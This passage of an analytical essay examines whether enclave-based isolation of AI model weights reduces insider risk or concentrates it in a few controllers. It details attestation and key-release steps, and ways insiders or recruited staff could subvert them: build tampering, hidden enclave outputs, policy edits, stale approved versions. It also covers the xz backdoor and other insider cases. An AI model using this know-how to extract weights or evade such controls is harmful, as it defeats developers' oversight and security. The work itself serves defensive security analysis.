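# Does hardware isolation of AI model weights reduce insider risk or concentrate it in fewer people?

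## Who still has power over the weights after hardware isolation

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. The largest models of 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models inside protected hardware. (Anthropic develops the Claude models; Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.) Stored as files, these weights take up terabytes. Anyone who has a full copy, knows the architecture (the order and layout of the calculations) and can get enough suitable chips can run the model, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

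A copy of the weights is more useful to a thief than an account with the developer, because many of the restrictions on a model are not in the weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights. Fable 5 went on general release with broader filters against dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 went only to invited organisations, as a security blogger explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and can also train away the refusals the developer built in.

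Some of the people best placed to copy the weights work for the developer or for the companies that host its servers. An insider is a person who misuses authorised access or authority, whether willingly, under pressure or through deception by someone else. Hardware isolation reduces the number of people with that access by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). An enclave is a protected part of a machine whose memory the machine's own operating system and administrators are meant to be unable to read. Encryption on disk and across networks is already routine, and enclaves add protection while the weights are in use. Plaintext weights must exist somewhere while the model runs, because it has to multiply them with the user's input, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that methods for calculating on encrypted numbers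 are not yet practical at this scale.

### How an enclave loads a model

The details differ between cloud companies, but the white paper and NVIDIA's guide *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describe much the same sequence.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. A second key encrypts the key to that file. The second key stays inside a key-management system (KMS), a service that decrypts things for authorised callers and never hands out its own keys.
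2. A program on the server starts the enclave from a packaged piece of software, the image. From then on debugging tools do not work on the enclave, and a single fixed channel connects it to the rest of the server.
3. The hardware computes fingerprints of the image, the operating system underneath it and the way the machine booted, and signs them. This signed statement is the attestation. It also carries a public key that the enclave has just made for the occasion.
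4. The KMS checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones. The rule it applies is the key-release policy. In NVIDIA's version a separate attestation service does the comparing, and may consult the chip maker about the hardware.
5. If everything matches, the KMS decrypts the file key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it over. The server that passes the message along cannot read it.
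6. The enclave fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them in protected memory and moves them to the AI chip. Some chips, NVIDIA's H100 among them, have enclave features of their own, so the weights can stay encrypted on the way. Other designs attach an ordinary chip to the processor's enclave and send the weights across unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as "not airtight".
7. Prompts go in and answers come out. The weights stay inside.

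Attestation establishes which program is running in the enclave, but not whether that program can be trusted with the weights. The program has to read the weights to do its job, and only the way somebody wrote its code prevents it from sending them out along with the answers. The list of approved fingerprints also depends on people, since someone either typed it in or configured the system that produces it.

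### Who loses access and who keeps it

On an ordinary server, a large and loosely defined group can access the weights. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, for example, Anthropic counts as "sophisticated insiders" everyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The hosting company's staff add to this group. An enclave that works as designed removes access for most of these people. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which describes what the company's protection covers, anyone with privileged access to the host, storage, network or data centre should be unable to see weights or keys "through normal platform control".

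| Person | On an ordinary server | With an enclave that works as designed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server or cloud administrator | Can read the weights in memory | Cannot read them with normal tools; can still switch the machine off |
| Storage administrator | Can copy the file, and read it if they can also reach the key | Can copy a file they cannot read |
| Engineer who debugs the running model | Can inspect its memory | Cannot, as long as debugging is off |
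| Author or builder of the serving software | Writes some of the code that runs near the weights | Writes the code that handles the weights |
| Administrator of the key-release policy | One of many people with a route to the weights | Can grant decryption |
| Worker with physical access to the server | Can tamper with the hardware | Still can, with more skill and equipment |
| Researcher with a copy from training | Can copy it | Unchanged |

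The middle rows hold the controllers: the people who can change enclave code, build or sign its releases, or edit the key-release policy.

Neither threat model deals much with controllers as individuals. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the model's owner, the customer and the cloud company as three parties who distrust one another, and treat each party as a unit. NVIDIA considers a similar case, in which a developer puts a proprietary model on a customer's own machines, though it observes that leading developers mostly protect their models by serving them through the cloud instead. NVIDIA's list of threats it does not protect against includes a malicious image supplied by the model provider, vulnerable code inside the enclave and a compromised attestation or key-release administrator. In NVIDIA's setting, the malicious image endangers the customer's data, because a developer has no reason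 to steal its own weights, but inside an AI company, one employee who gets a malicious image approved can steal the weights.

### What each person could do alone

Whoever writes the enclave program could add a hidden output or leave in a flaw that an accomplice knows about. In a well-run system, neither is enough by itself, because changing the program changes its fingerprint, and the KMS withholds the key until other people have reviewed, built and approved the new version. Source review is the main way to catch such tampering. A hidden output should be fairly easy to see in a small program. A planted flaw is harder to spot because it looks like an honest mistake, and a reviewer who finds one may never learn whether it was deliberate. The program is only a general loader, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that one version can serve many models and may seldom need to change, which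 leaves time to read each change slowly. But the image also contains an operating system, libraries such as PyTorch and other outside software, written mostly by people who never worked for the company.

A reviewer cannot put code into the enclave, but a dishonest one can approve a change they know to be bad or keep quiet about a colleague's honest mistake. Approving a change puts the reviewer's name on the record, while keeping quiet leaves no trace, and only a second reader is likely to catch the mistake. In its February report, Anthropic says that people review changes to its shared code before they go in, and that a Claude model looks for obvious vulnerabilities and for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects. The automatic review mainly covers infrastructure code, which presumably would include an enclave program.

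Reviewers read source code, but the hardware fingerprints the finished image. The build operator controls the steps in between and could add something that appears in no source file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for this reason. The best test they offer is a reproducible build, in which a second party builds the same source separately and compares the results, so that any addition shows up as a mismatch. This works only if every stage, from compiling the program to packaging the enclave, gives identical output each time. Otherwise, somebody has to use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source. If nobody does either, the hardware will attest to an image whose contents only the build operator knows.

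The release signer's power depends on the policy, which someone else writes. If the KMS accepts only fingerprints on a list, signing a bad image does not unlock the weights. If it accepts any image with the company's signature, the signer can authorise a private version that no reviewer has seen, and has nearly as much power as the policy administrator. A record of every signature, which the signer cannot edit, would make it possible to detect a release that does not match any reviewed code.

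The policy administrator has the shortest route to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that whoever may edit the KMS policy "can technically decrypt the model architecture & weights", even if the policy is correct at the time. The administrator can change who receives the key without tampering with the enclave. They would also need the encrypted file, but encryption was meant to let the company store that file under looser security. The white paper lists "insider threat recruitment" as one way an outsider could gain this power, along with social engineering, a compromised workstation and a leaked access token.

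The history of changes to the policy would show what the administrator had done, as would a log of each use of the KMS to decrypt weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to keep. They also suggest that for especially risky models the KMS could stay offline until an enclave needs it, which would make a stray request harder to send. The logs are reliable only if the administrator can't alter them, and an administrator of the whole cloud account may well be able to change the policy and tamper with the logs too. Logs also show a decryption only after it has happened, and changing the key then does nothing about a copy already made.

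Who counts as the policy administrator depends on where the KMS runs. If it is the cloud company's own service, the power belongs to the administrators of the developer's cloud account and ultimately to the cloud company. Running the KMS on the developer's own machine shuts out the cloud company, but the developer's engineers then have to write the code that checks attestations, and a mistake or deliberate flaw in that code lets in the wrong program. The third option is to put the KMS inside the enclave, so the key never leaves protected memory. The research organisation RAND in effect requires this at the two highest levels of its 2024 scale for weight security. This option shifts much of the policy administrator's power to the people who write and build the enclave.

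A dishonest insider can sometimes weaken the isolation by failing to act. When engineers find a flaw in an old version of the enclave, somebody has to remove that version from the approved list. If an administrator deliberately leaves it there and claims to have forgotten, the flawed version can still obtain the key. Leaving a test setting on has a similar effect. In November 2026 it emerged that an intruder had breached a server at Phala, a company that sells only enclave-based inference. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that the server was running in a developer bypass mode, so its enclave gave no protection. That case concerned customers' prompts, and there is no suggestion that an insider left the setting on, though it would be hard to tell if one had.

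NVIDIA divides the work among seven parties and sets out what each controls, but none of them is a manager. An executive with no technical permissions may still be able to order a policy change, tell a reviewer to hurry, or give two of these jobs to the same loyal subordinate. The executive can't do anything to the enclave without someone else's help, but if one policy administrator can release the key, anyone that administrator obeys can have it released. The technical records would show the subordinate's name, and only a written order, or a subordinate willing to report a spoken one, would link the executive to the action. Requiring several people to approve reduces this risk only if they don't all report to the same boss.

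Isolation has not removed an older kind of insider, the data-centre worker with physical access to the hardware. NVIDIA's protection does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which leak information through signals such as timing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also count physical access among the risks built into the hardware. In 2025 researchers defeated enclave protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA with less than $1,000 of equipment. A worker acting alone would still need uncommon skill, so the more plausible threat is a worker who lets in someone else's equipment. Attestation might miss this because it only covers software, but cameras, seals, hardware inspections or unexplained outages might reveal it.

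People whom the developer does not employ also have power over the weights. Hardware isolation depends on the secret keys that the hardware uses to sign attestations. If someone at a chip maker or a cloud company leaked one of these keys, or planted a flaw in a product before delivery, an outsider could pass off a false enclave as an approved one, and the developer would not find the problem in its own reviews.

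### Copies outside the enclave

The discussion so far covers only weights being used to serve customers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their paper to inference (running a finished model), leaving out training, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings). They also warn that insecure backups could defeat the whole effort. Unless training also takes place in an enclave, the developer's storage contains plaintext weights when the model is finished.

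The paper offers two remedies. A developer can harden the training servers and destroy the plaintext copy as soon as it has made the encrypted one, or it can train the model inside an enclave from the start, so that even its own staff never have direct access. Destroying the plaintext is easier, but the developer has to know where every copy is. Training runs save intermediate versions, research teams keep their own for experiments, and somebody has to vouch that the last one is gone. Training in an enclave avoids that problem but makes work harder for researchers, who often need to look at the weights. With either remedy, a thief can keep an encrypted copy for years in case the key leaks or the encryption fails, and a leaked key does more damage if the developer used it for many copies.

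If a developer isolates only the servers that answer customers, fewer people can access those servers, but just as many can access the research copies of the weights. A researcher who can read a recent copy on a training cluster does not need to corrupt any controller to get the weights.

### What developers had deployed by December 2026

Most of what companies have announced is meant to hide customers' data from the developer rather than the weights from the developer's staff, although the same hardware can do both. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service in which the Canadian developer Cohere cannot see its customers' prompts. NVIDIA is working with Apple and Google to run some of Apple's AI features on protected NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud, also to protect users' privacy. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, according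 to Miller. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), covers automated safety checks on customer content that OpenAI's staff cannot read, but does not mention weights.

Anthropic has published more than most about weight security, but the ten notable controls listed in its February report do not include enclaves. They do include limits on how fast data can leave sensitive networks, approval by a second employee for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts. Going by the blogger's commentary, the August report lists the same ten, still leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope, and adds that no leading developer currently defends against them. Anthropic redacted parts of both passages, so an enclave could exist without appearing there. The company's white paper sets out a design, which *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper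 proposing an open system of this kind, describes as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. *OpenPcc* also criticizes Google's Private AI Compute as hard for outsiders to check because its code is closed.

Anthropic wrote in an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". The surrounding text describes air-gapped systems, which are cut off from outside networks, rather than enclaves. Air-gapping restricts how weights can leave but does not by itself stop an administrator from reading them. The plan is a real change from May, when the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The update also added goals for physical security in data centres, as Anthropic builds more of its own.

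Hardware support is improving unevenly. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 processors. This matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip. But Anthropic also uses Amazon's and Google's chips, across three cloud companies, and elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. Tools meant specifically for weights are newer still. Pogorelec (2026) describes OPAQUE's proposal for tying weights to approved machines in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, but the proposal's public demonstration uses made-up attestation evidence instead of real chips.

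## The case that removing broad access lowers total risk

The argument for isolation usually begins with the number of people who can access the weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 weight security report, said that hundreds of people had access even at the developers most serious about security. He called that "way too much" and doubted that any chief executive could name even 50 employees who almost certainly would not steal the weights.

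Most of those hundreds had a good reason for their access. Engineers build and run the models, and interpretability researchers study them. Nevo therefore proposed letting people keep working with the weights without being able to copy them. A developer would first gather every copy into one controlled system, then reduce the number of people who can read the weights, and then give everyone else a restricted way to use them. Customers already have this kind of restricted access, since they can query a model but cannot read its weights. An enclave restricts a server administrator in much the same way.

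Nevo suggested two options for researchers who need more than that. They could send their own code to a secure server that limits all output to about 100 bits per second. At that rate, extracting a terabyte would take about 2,500 years. For the rare job that needs unrestricted access to the weights, researchers could work in a secured room and take no data out. These measures would protect some of the research copies that an enclave for serving customers leaves exposed. They would also annoy people, and some employees had already complained to the RAND team about the idea of using only pre-approved code.

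### How isolation could lower the total

A volunteer, meaning an insider who decides alone to steal or sabotage, can copy the weights on the evening of a bad performance review if they have plaintext access. If an enclave protects the weights, the same person has to get a malicious change through code review or gain control over the key-release policy. That takes time and particular skills, and many people who would copy weights they already had access to would never attempt it.

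Isolation also makes honest mistakes less dangerous. An employee who saves the weights to a laptop for convenience, or leaves them in a badly protected storage folder, can expose them only if the copy is readable. Nevo said in 2024 that AI developers had not fully implemented even basic central control of copies. An employee who can get only the encrypted file can still lose it, but whoever finds it would also need the key. This is probably the strongest argument for isolation, because the protection doesn't depend on monitoring.

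Isolation also reduces what an outsider can do with a stolen account. A server can't easily distinguish an administrator from someone who has the administrator's password and login token, so a hacker with both has an insider's access without recruiting anyone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic design for this by assuming the attacker already controls every machine and storage system around the enclave. If the enclave works, taking over an administrator's account gives the attacker no more access than the design already assumes.

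Enclave providers promise different levels of protection against this route. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to make it no longer "economically or logically viable". Amazon designed its Nitro system to keep its own operators out entirely, put that guarantee in its service terms and had an outside firm verify it. Neither level of protection helps if the stolen account belongs to someone who can edit the key-release policy.

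A stolen account may also let the thief use the model. Someone inside the company network could send it far more questions than an ordinary customer could, perhaps with less monitoring, and train a copy on the answers. Nevo reported that some of the experts RAND consulted thought reproducing a large model this way was trivial, while others thought it was mathematically impossible. He warned against being confident that it couldn't be done.

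Isolation also gives reviewers less to examine. On an ordinary server, administrators log in, inspect memory and move large files as part of their jobs, so a theft can look like routine work. After isolation, the main software routes to the weights are a new version of the enclave, a change to the key-release policy and an unusual request for the key. A company can afford to have senior people review each of these. Schneier, a security researcher, points out in *Protecting Against Leakers* that requiring two people for a task can double personnel costs, and that a top-secret clearance costs the US government about $4,000 per person. Few companies would pay for a second person to work alongside each of hundreds of engineers, but many could pay for one to check a handful of changes a month. Schneier concludes that the best defence is to need fewer trusted people.

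How often these changes would happen depends on the developer. Third-party software in the enclave image needs security fixes, and a company that keeps adjusting its serving code for speed will keep producing new images. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs. If a developer still releases a new image every day, its reviewers will start skimming them.

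The last argument is that isolation can leave evidence of insider misuse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that with a key-management system, access depends on authorisation in the policy rather than on "knowing the key". Someone who has copied a key can use it later, on another machine, without telling anyone, whereas someone who needs authorisation has to change the policy or get different code approved, and a well-run system records who made the change. That record should deter insiders who fear losing their jobs or going to prison, and it gives investigators a starting point.

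Nevo found enthusiasm for enclaves across the industry and shared it, but he told developers "do not fool yourselves that you are now fully secure". The gaps he listed included the need to trust the people who set the system up and make sure it runs the right code.

### Three thefts that relied on ordinary access

The best-known recent insider cases show how much people can take with the access their jobs give them. None of the three below involved model weights, so an enclave around a model would not have stopped them. The more useful question is whether an enclave would stop someone with the same kind of access at an AI company from stealing the weights.

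Edward Snowden worked in Hawaii as a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). He had been one of about 1,000 system administrators who helped run the agency's networks, according to The Fiscal Times. Packet Storm, a security news site, says he took about a million and a half files between August 2012 and May 2013. The security company Sophos writes that he used his own access and also tricked colleagues into giving him their credentials, though Snowden has denied tricking them. The theft became public in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing the documents and Snowden named himself as the source.

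Documents are hard to protect from this sort of theft because people have to read them. If the NSA had encrypted its files so that administrators could store and move them without opening them, Snowden could have taken less with his own account, but a colleague's password would still have opened whatever that colleague could read. A model can answer customers without anyone reading its weights, so a developer can deny all its server administrators access to the weights and still run the service. An administrator with Snowden's access and a few borrowed passwords could extract the weights from an isolated server only if one of the passwords belonged to a controller or the enclave had a flaw.

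In response, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said in August 2013 that the agency was reducing its system administrators "by about 90 percent" and automating much of their work. In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, Schneier (2013) asked whether any administrator believed that automation could replace 90% of the job, or that it would improve security. He was more favourable to the cut itself. *Protecting Against Leakers* treats it as the right kind of defence, though one that came too late.

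The NSA did not make the cut as announced. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general examined seven of the agency's new security measures. Government Executive (2017) reports that the NSA had carried out four of them, including two-person access to data centres and two-stage logins for administrators. Packet Storm adds that the auditors still found poorly secured server racks and high-risk users without the two-stage login. The NSA fell short on the other three measures, which concerned the kind of access Snowden had. It had not fully introduced technology to oversee its privileged users, and it had not effectively reduced the number of those users or the number of people allowed to transfer data. Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* reproduces a comment by the journalist Marcy Wheeler that the agency also lacked solid documentation of how many such people it had.

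This audit is weak evidence about what a real cut in access would have achieved, since the agency apparently never made one. It does show that access lists are hard to keep short, because every urgent job gives somebody a reason to add a name back. An enclave removes the administrators' access by technical means, whatever their job titles, but the list of people who can edit the key-release policy can still grow in the same way. A developer that claims to have reduced access should be able to state how many people could decrypt the weights before isolation and how many can now.

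Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, told US regulators in May 2025 that criminals had paid low-level support workers outside the United States to collect customer data. These workers were recruited insiders, meaning people whom an outsider pays, persuades, deceives or threatens. They could see the data because they needed it to help customers. The criminals obtained names, addresses, images of identity documents and account details for less than 1% of the exchange's monthly customers. Coinbase's monitoring had caught workers looking at records without a business reason, and the company had dismissed them. It recognised the incidents as a single campaign only after the criminals demanded $20 million in writing. Coinbase refused to pay and estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million.

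Criminals who bribed Coinbase support workers got customers' details but, by Coinbase's account, no passwords, private keys or way to move customers' money. They had to use the details to impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into sending funds themselves. The case therefore supports narrow access, although an enclave is little use when data has to appear on a support worker's screen, since the worker can photograph it. Isolation would put many of an AI company's administrators in a similar position, because criminals could still bribe them but they would have no readable weights to sell.

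Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the closest of the three to an AI developer's situation. Google hired him in 2019 to work on the software for its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job authorised him to see confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them. Google had already restricted the most sensitive files to employees whose work related to them, including Ding. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account. He copied their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop and uploaded the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. About three weeks after the first upload, he received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He later founded his own company in Shanghai.

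Google logged employees' file transfers throughout this period. In December 2023 it noticed Ding uploading more files, this time from China to a second account. The Justice Department says he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Around 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. It searched his network history only after that, and found the earlier uploads 19 months after they began. Security video showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge to make it look as if he was in the office. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

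A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stand. On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, MLex, 2026). Ding was appealing in October, when the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

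Ding took chip specifications and software designs, which an enclave for weights would not have covered. If he had wanted weights and had been able to read them, isolation would have been a serious obstacle. But his case counts against the argument about evidence, because Google had the evidence in its logs all along and still missed a theft that the judge called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

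Supporters of isolation can fairly answer that employees at a large company transfer files constantly, while changes to a key-release policy should be few enough for someone to read every one. But that person would have to read each change before it took effect. A thief who expects to be abroad by the time he is identified also has less reason to fear being identified.

### Secrets that employees know

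Ding's files show that developers have valuable secrets besides weights, so isolating weights can lower only part of total insider risk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines one large group of these secrets, the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its algorithmic insights are spread across code on laptops, shared documents, messages between colleagues and people's memories.

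Important ideas take up much less data than model weights. At Nevo's limit of 100 bits per second, a terabyte of weights would take millennia to copy out, but a page of plain text would take about four minutes. An employee can also pass on an idea in conversation, and a visitor can read one off a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat casual talk and conference presentations as major risks that technical controls alone cannot address.

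These ideas are worth stealing. According to the RAND report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. A thief who obtained several years of these improvements could skip a great deal of research, but would still need chips, data and skilled people to train a model. Stolen weights are a finished model that somebody else has paid for, which is a good reason to protect them first. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, so isolating them protects some know-how as well.

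RAND's main remedy for the rest is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people know all of an important method. At the two highest levels of protection, this could involve isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such rules to interfere with daily work more than weight security does, and accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights much more strongly than its ideas. A foreign intelligence service that could not get the weights might then ask researchers about their methods. The experts in the RAND study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability.

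## The case that a few people become more valuable targets

An intelligence service that wants the weights themselves still has to find somebody who can decrypt them. Before isolation it could try any of several hundred employees, but afterwards only the controllers are worth pursuing. Suppose the service can cultivate ten people at a company at once, which means learning about their lives, arranging to meet them and waiting for an opening. If 300 people have access, it reaches only one in thirty, but if there are ten controllers, it can reach them all and spend years on each.

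Controllers are probably easy to identify. Few engineers know how to build enclaves, and those who do have good reason to mention it on their CVs. The company's code repository normally records who wrote and approved each change, so an ordinary employee, or a hacker with an ordinary employee's password, could list their names.

A corrupt controller can also do more damage than a corrupt server administrator. An administrator on an ordinary system can copy the models on the machines they manage, but a controller may be able to reach every model the company has, because one enclave program can load many of them. A flaw the controller planted would also remain when the next model arrived, so a recruiter would want to keep a controller in place for years. The controller could instead weaken the key-release policy and let someone else steal the models months later.

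The company may also be watching less closely. If managers believe that the hardware protects the weights, they have less reason to pay for monitoring, though this is a guess about how organisations behave. By design, enclaves also prevent the company's own security team from inspecting the running program's memory, so the team can only watch what goes in and out.

### Evidence that attackers concentrate on a few people

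Iran kept the control systems at its Natanz uranium enrichment plant off the internet, but the Stuxnet computer worm still sabotaged the plant. The appendix on attack methods in RAND's weight security report (2024) cites a Yahoo News account of how the attackers did this. They reportedly attacked five suppliers in preparation and set up several front companies just to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device. Few people could carry anything into Natanz, so the attackers put a great deal of money and planning into one who could.

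A breach at LastPass, a password manager company, is a closer parallel to hardware isolation. In 2022 only four of its engineers had the keys to decrypt the backups it kept in cloud storage. LastPass later said the attacker targeted one of the four because the company's own data centres were well protected. The attacker broke into the engineer's home computer through a flaw in a media program, recorded the master password as the engineer typed it, and copied backups of customers' password vaults. Automated warnings from the cloud provider revealed the intrusion only after the attacker had copied the backups.

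The LastPass engineer was careless at worst, and nobody recruited them. But LastPass had done what advocates of isolation recommend, encrypting the data and giving the keys to very few people, and the attacker still found one of those people.

Both examples are successful attacks, which makes them a biased sample. An intelligence service that looked at a group of four, found no way in and gave up would not have told anyone. Natanz and LastPass show that capable attackers sometimes put great effort into one person, but not how often such efforts fail.

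### How an outsider would recruit a controller

Recruitment usually begins with a search for people who have access and are vulnerable or influential. According to RAND, the first contact is often professional, with a stranger using a false identity to offer an attractive business deal or academic collaboration, but it may also be romantic. Recruiters meet targets at conferences, online and in places where the target group spends its free time.

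Bribery is the simplest method. RAND's examples include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow and said he did it purely for money, though people who knew him suspected other motives too. AI engineers earn far more than the support workers whom criminals bribed at Coinbase, so a bribe would have to be large, but a state could afford it. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Paying a controller $10 million for either model's weights would have cost far less than training it.

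A bribe can be disguised, as in RAND's example of a company that pays somebody to try out its "great new demo product". A policy administrator who installed the demo on a work laptop might unknowingly give an attacker control of the laptop, and with it the power to change who receives the key.

Coercion works on people who would refuse money. An attacker can threaten a person or their family with violence, or threaten the person with prison or financial ruin. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their relatives. States have the most leverage, but even a minor criminal can find out where somebody lives. An attacker can also create leverage by persuading the target to break a small rule, then threatening to report them unless they do more. For example, a code reviewer might approve a change without reading it as a favour to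 a friend, who keeps the messages and later uses them to blackmail the reviewer.

An employee may not know that the person recruiting them is a foreign agent. RAND points out that the agent can pose as anybody and choose a cause the employee already believes in, whereas people without experience of espionage tend to imagine an agent who has to talk a loyal employee into treason and risks being reported. The agent can offer a plan for more transparency to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or a way to slow AI down to one who thinks it is advancing too fast. Strong views on both subjects are common among people who work in AI. A recruiter could tell a reviewer that a small hidden output would let outside safety researchers check what the company was really running, and the reviewer might agree in good conscience.

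Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. The Cubans recruited her through her opposition to American policy in Central America. She agreed to help them before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, so her case is also an example of what RAND calls candidate placement, in which an adversary recruits and trains people before they apply for a sensitive job. Placement is slow and expensive, but many organisations select for similar qualities, so a state can prepare candidates without knowing which company they will join.

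RAND's other examples of placement include Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union, and Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola. Jin is a weak example because an American judge, who convicted her of stealing trade secrets in 2012, acquitted her of economic espionage, and it is far from clear that anyone placed her at Motorola. Placing an agent on an enclave team is difficult because a team of six rarely hires, but a patient agent could join the AI company in a less sensitive job and apply for a transfer when somebody leaves.

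An adversary could also pressure the organisation instead of the controllers. RAND describes investors or funders who seem harmless at first and later use their financial leverage to demand access, perhaps through a collaboration with another institution. If the company's leaders agreed, the controllers would be carrying out an approved instruction. Concentration helps the adversary because an executive who wants to keep the arrangement quiet has fewer people to tell.

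### Three cases from outside AI

#### Eddie Tipton

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for American state lotteries. He also wrote the software that picked winning numbers, and an outside laboratory had certified it. Tipton had added a few lines that let him predict the numbers on only three dates a year, and only if the draw fell on certain weekdays and after a certain time in the evening. Otherwise the program worked properly, so anyone who tested its output would almost certainly have found it random.

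Tipton and his accomplices, including his brother, used the code on jackpots in five states between 2005 and 2011. He was caught because of a ticket worth about $16.5 million that he bought himself at a petrol station in Des Moines in December 2010. Almost a year later, hours before the deadline, a lawyer claimed the prize for a trust in Belize, but the Iowa Lottery refused to pay without knowing who had bought the ticket. In 2014 investigators released the shop's security video, and people who had worked with Tipton recognised him. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2015, before anyone had found the code. Investigators later recovered it from an old machine in Wisconsin, and he pleaded guilty in 2017.

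Attestation would not have stopped Tipton, because the machine was running the certified program. He was exposed because he needed to collect the money, and a thief of model weights has no prize to claim. A dishonest enclave author is safer than Tipton in that respect, but has to get the weights out of the building, while Tipton only had to remember the winning numbers. His case shows how much one person in a rare position can do, but he acted on his own initiative, without an outsider seeking him out.

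#### The xz Utils backdoor

Someone targeted Lasse Collin, who maintained xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, unpaid and largely alone. In late 2021 a contributor called Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The next year, several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to hand over some control. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health and that xz was a hobby. The accounts later went silent, and many people who have studied the messages believe they were part of the same operation. Tan became a co-maintainer and was soon publishing releases.

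In February 2024 Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor. It would have let whoever held a particular secret key run commands on many Linux servers through SSH, the standard program for remote logins. The part that activated the backdoor was in the release package but not in the public source code, and the rest was disguised as test files. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in late March because logins on his test machine took half a second longer than they should have. By then it had reached several test versions of Linux but few systems in everyday use. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was.

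In a single line that evidently refers to this case, RAND classifies the backdoor as an attack on suppliers and says a maintainer included it unknowingly. That is true of the Linux projects that adopted the release, but it omits that Tan became a maintainer of the backdoored software through patient human intelligence work.

This is the closest of the three cases to an enclave. An enclave image contains outside software of the same kind, and Tan exploited the difference between the reviewed source and the finished package, as a dishonest build operator would. A developer who built xz from the public source would have been safe, because the activating script was only in the finished package. A company is also better placed than Collin was, because it pays its engineers, meets them and can ask a second person to read their changes. But Freund found the backdoor by measuring a running program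 in detail, which nobody can do to a production enclave with debugging switched off. The developer could run the same measurements on a test copy outside the enclave, though a careful attacker would write the backdoor to stay inactive there.

#### Kidnappings of people who control cryptocurrency

The clearest examples of violence against people who hold keys come from cryptocurrency. Anyone with the secret key to a wallet can spend the money in it, and good encryption does not protect an owner from threats made in person. Security people call these "wrench attacks", after a cartoon in which it is cheaper to hit a man with a wrench than to break his encryption. Marilyne Ordekian, Gilberto Atondo-Siu, Alice Hutchings and Marie Vasek studied them in *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (2024), using 10 interviews with victims and experts, 146 news articles and 37 online forums. The attackers ranged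 from organised gangs to friends and relatives, and the crimes from blackmail to murder. Some victims had advanced security experience. Many victims kept quiet for fear of a second attack, so the true number of attacks is unknown.

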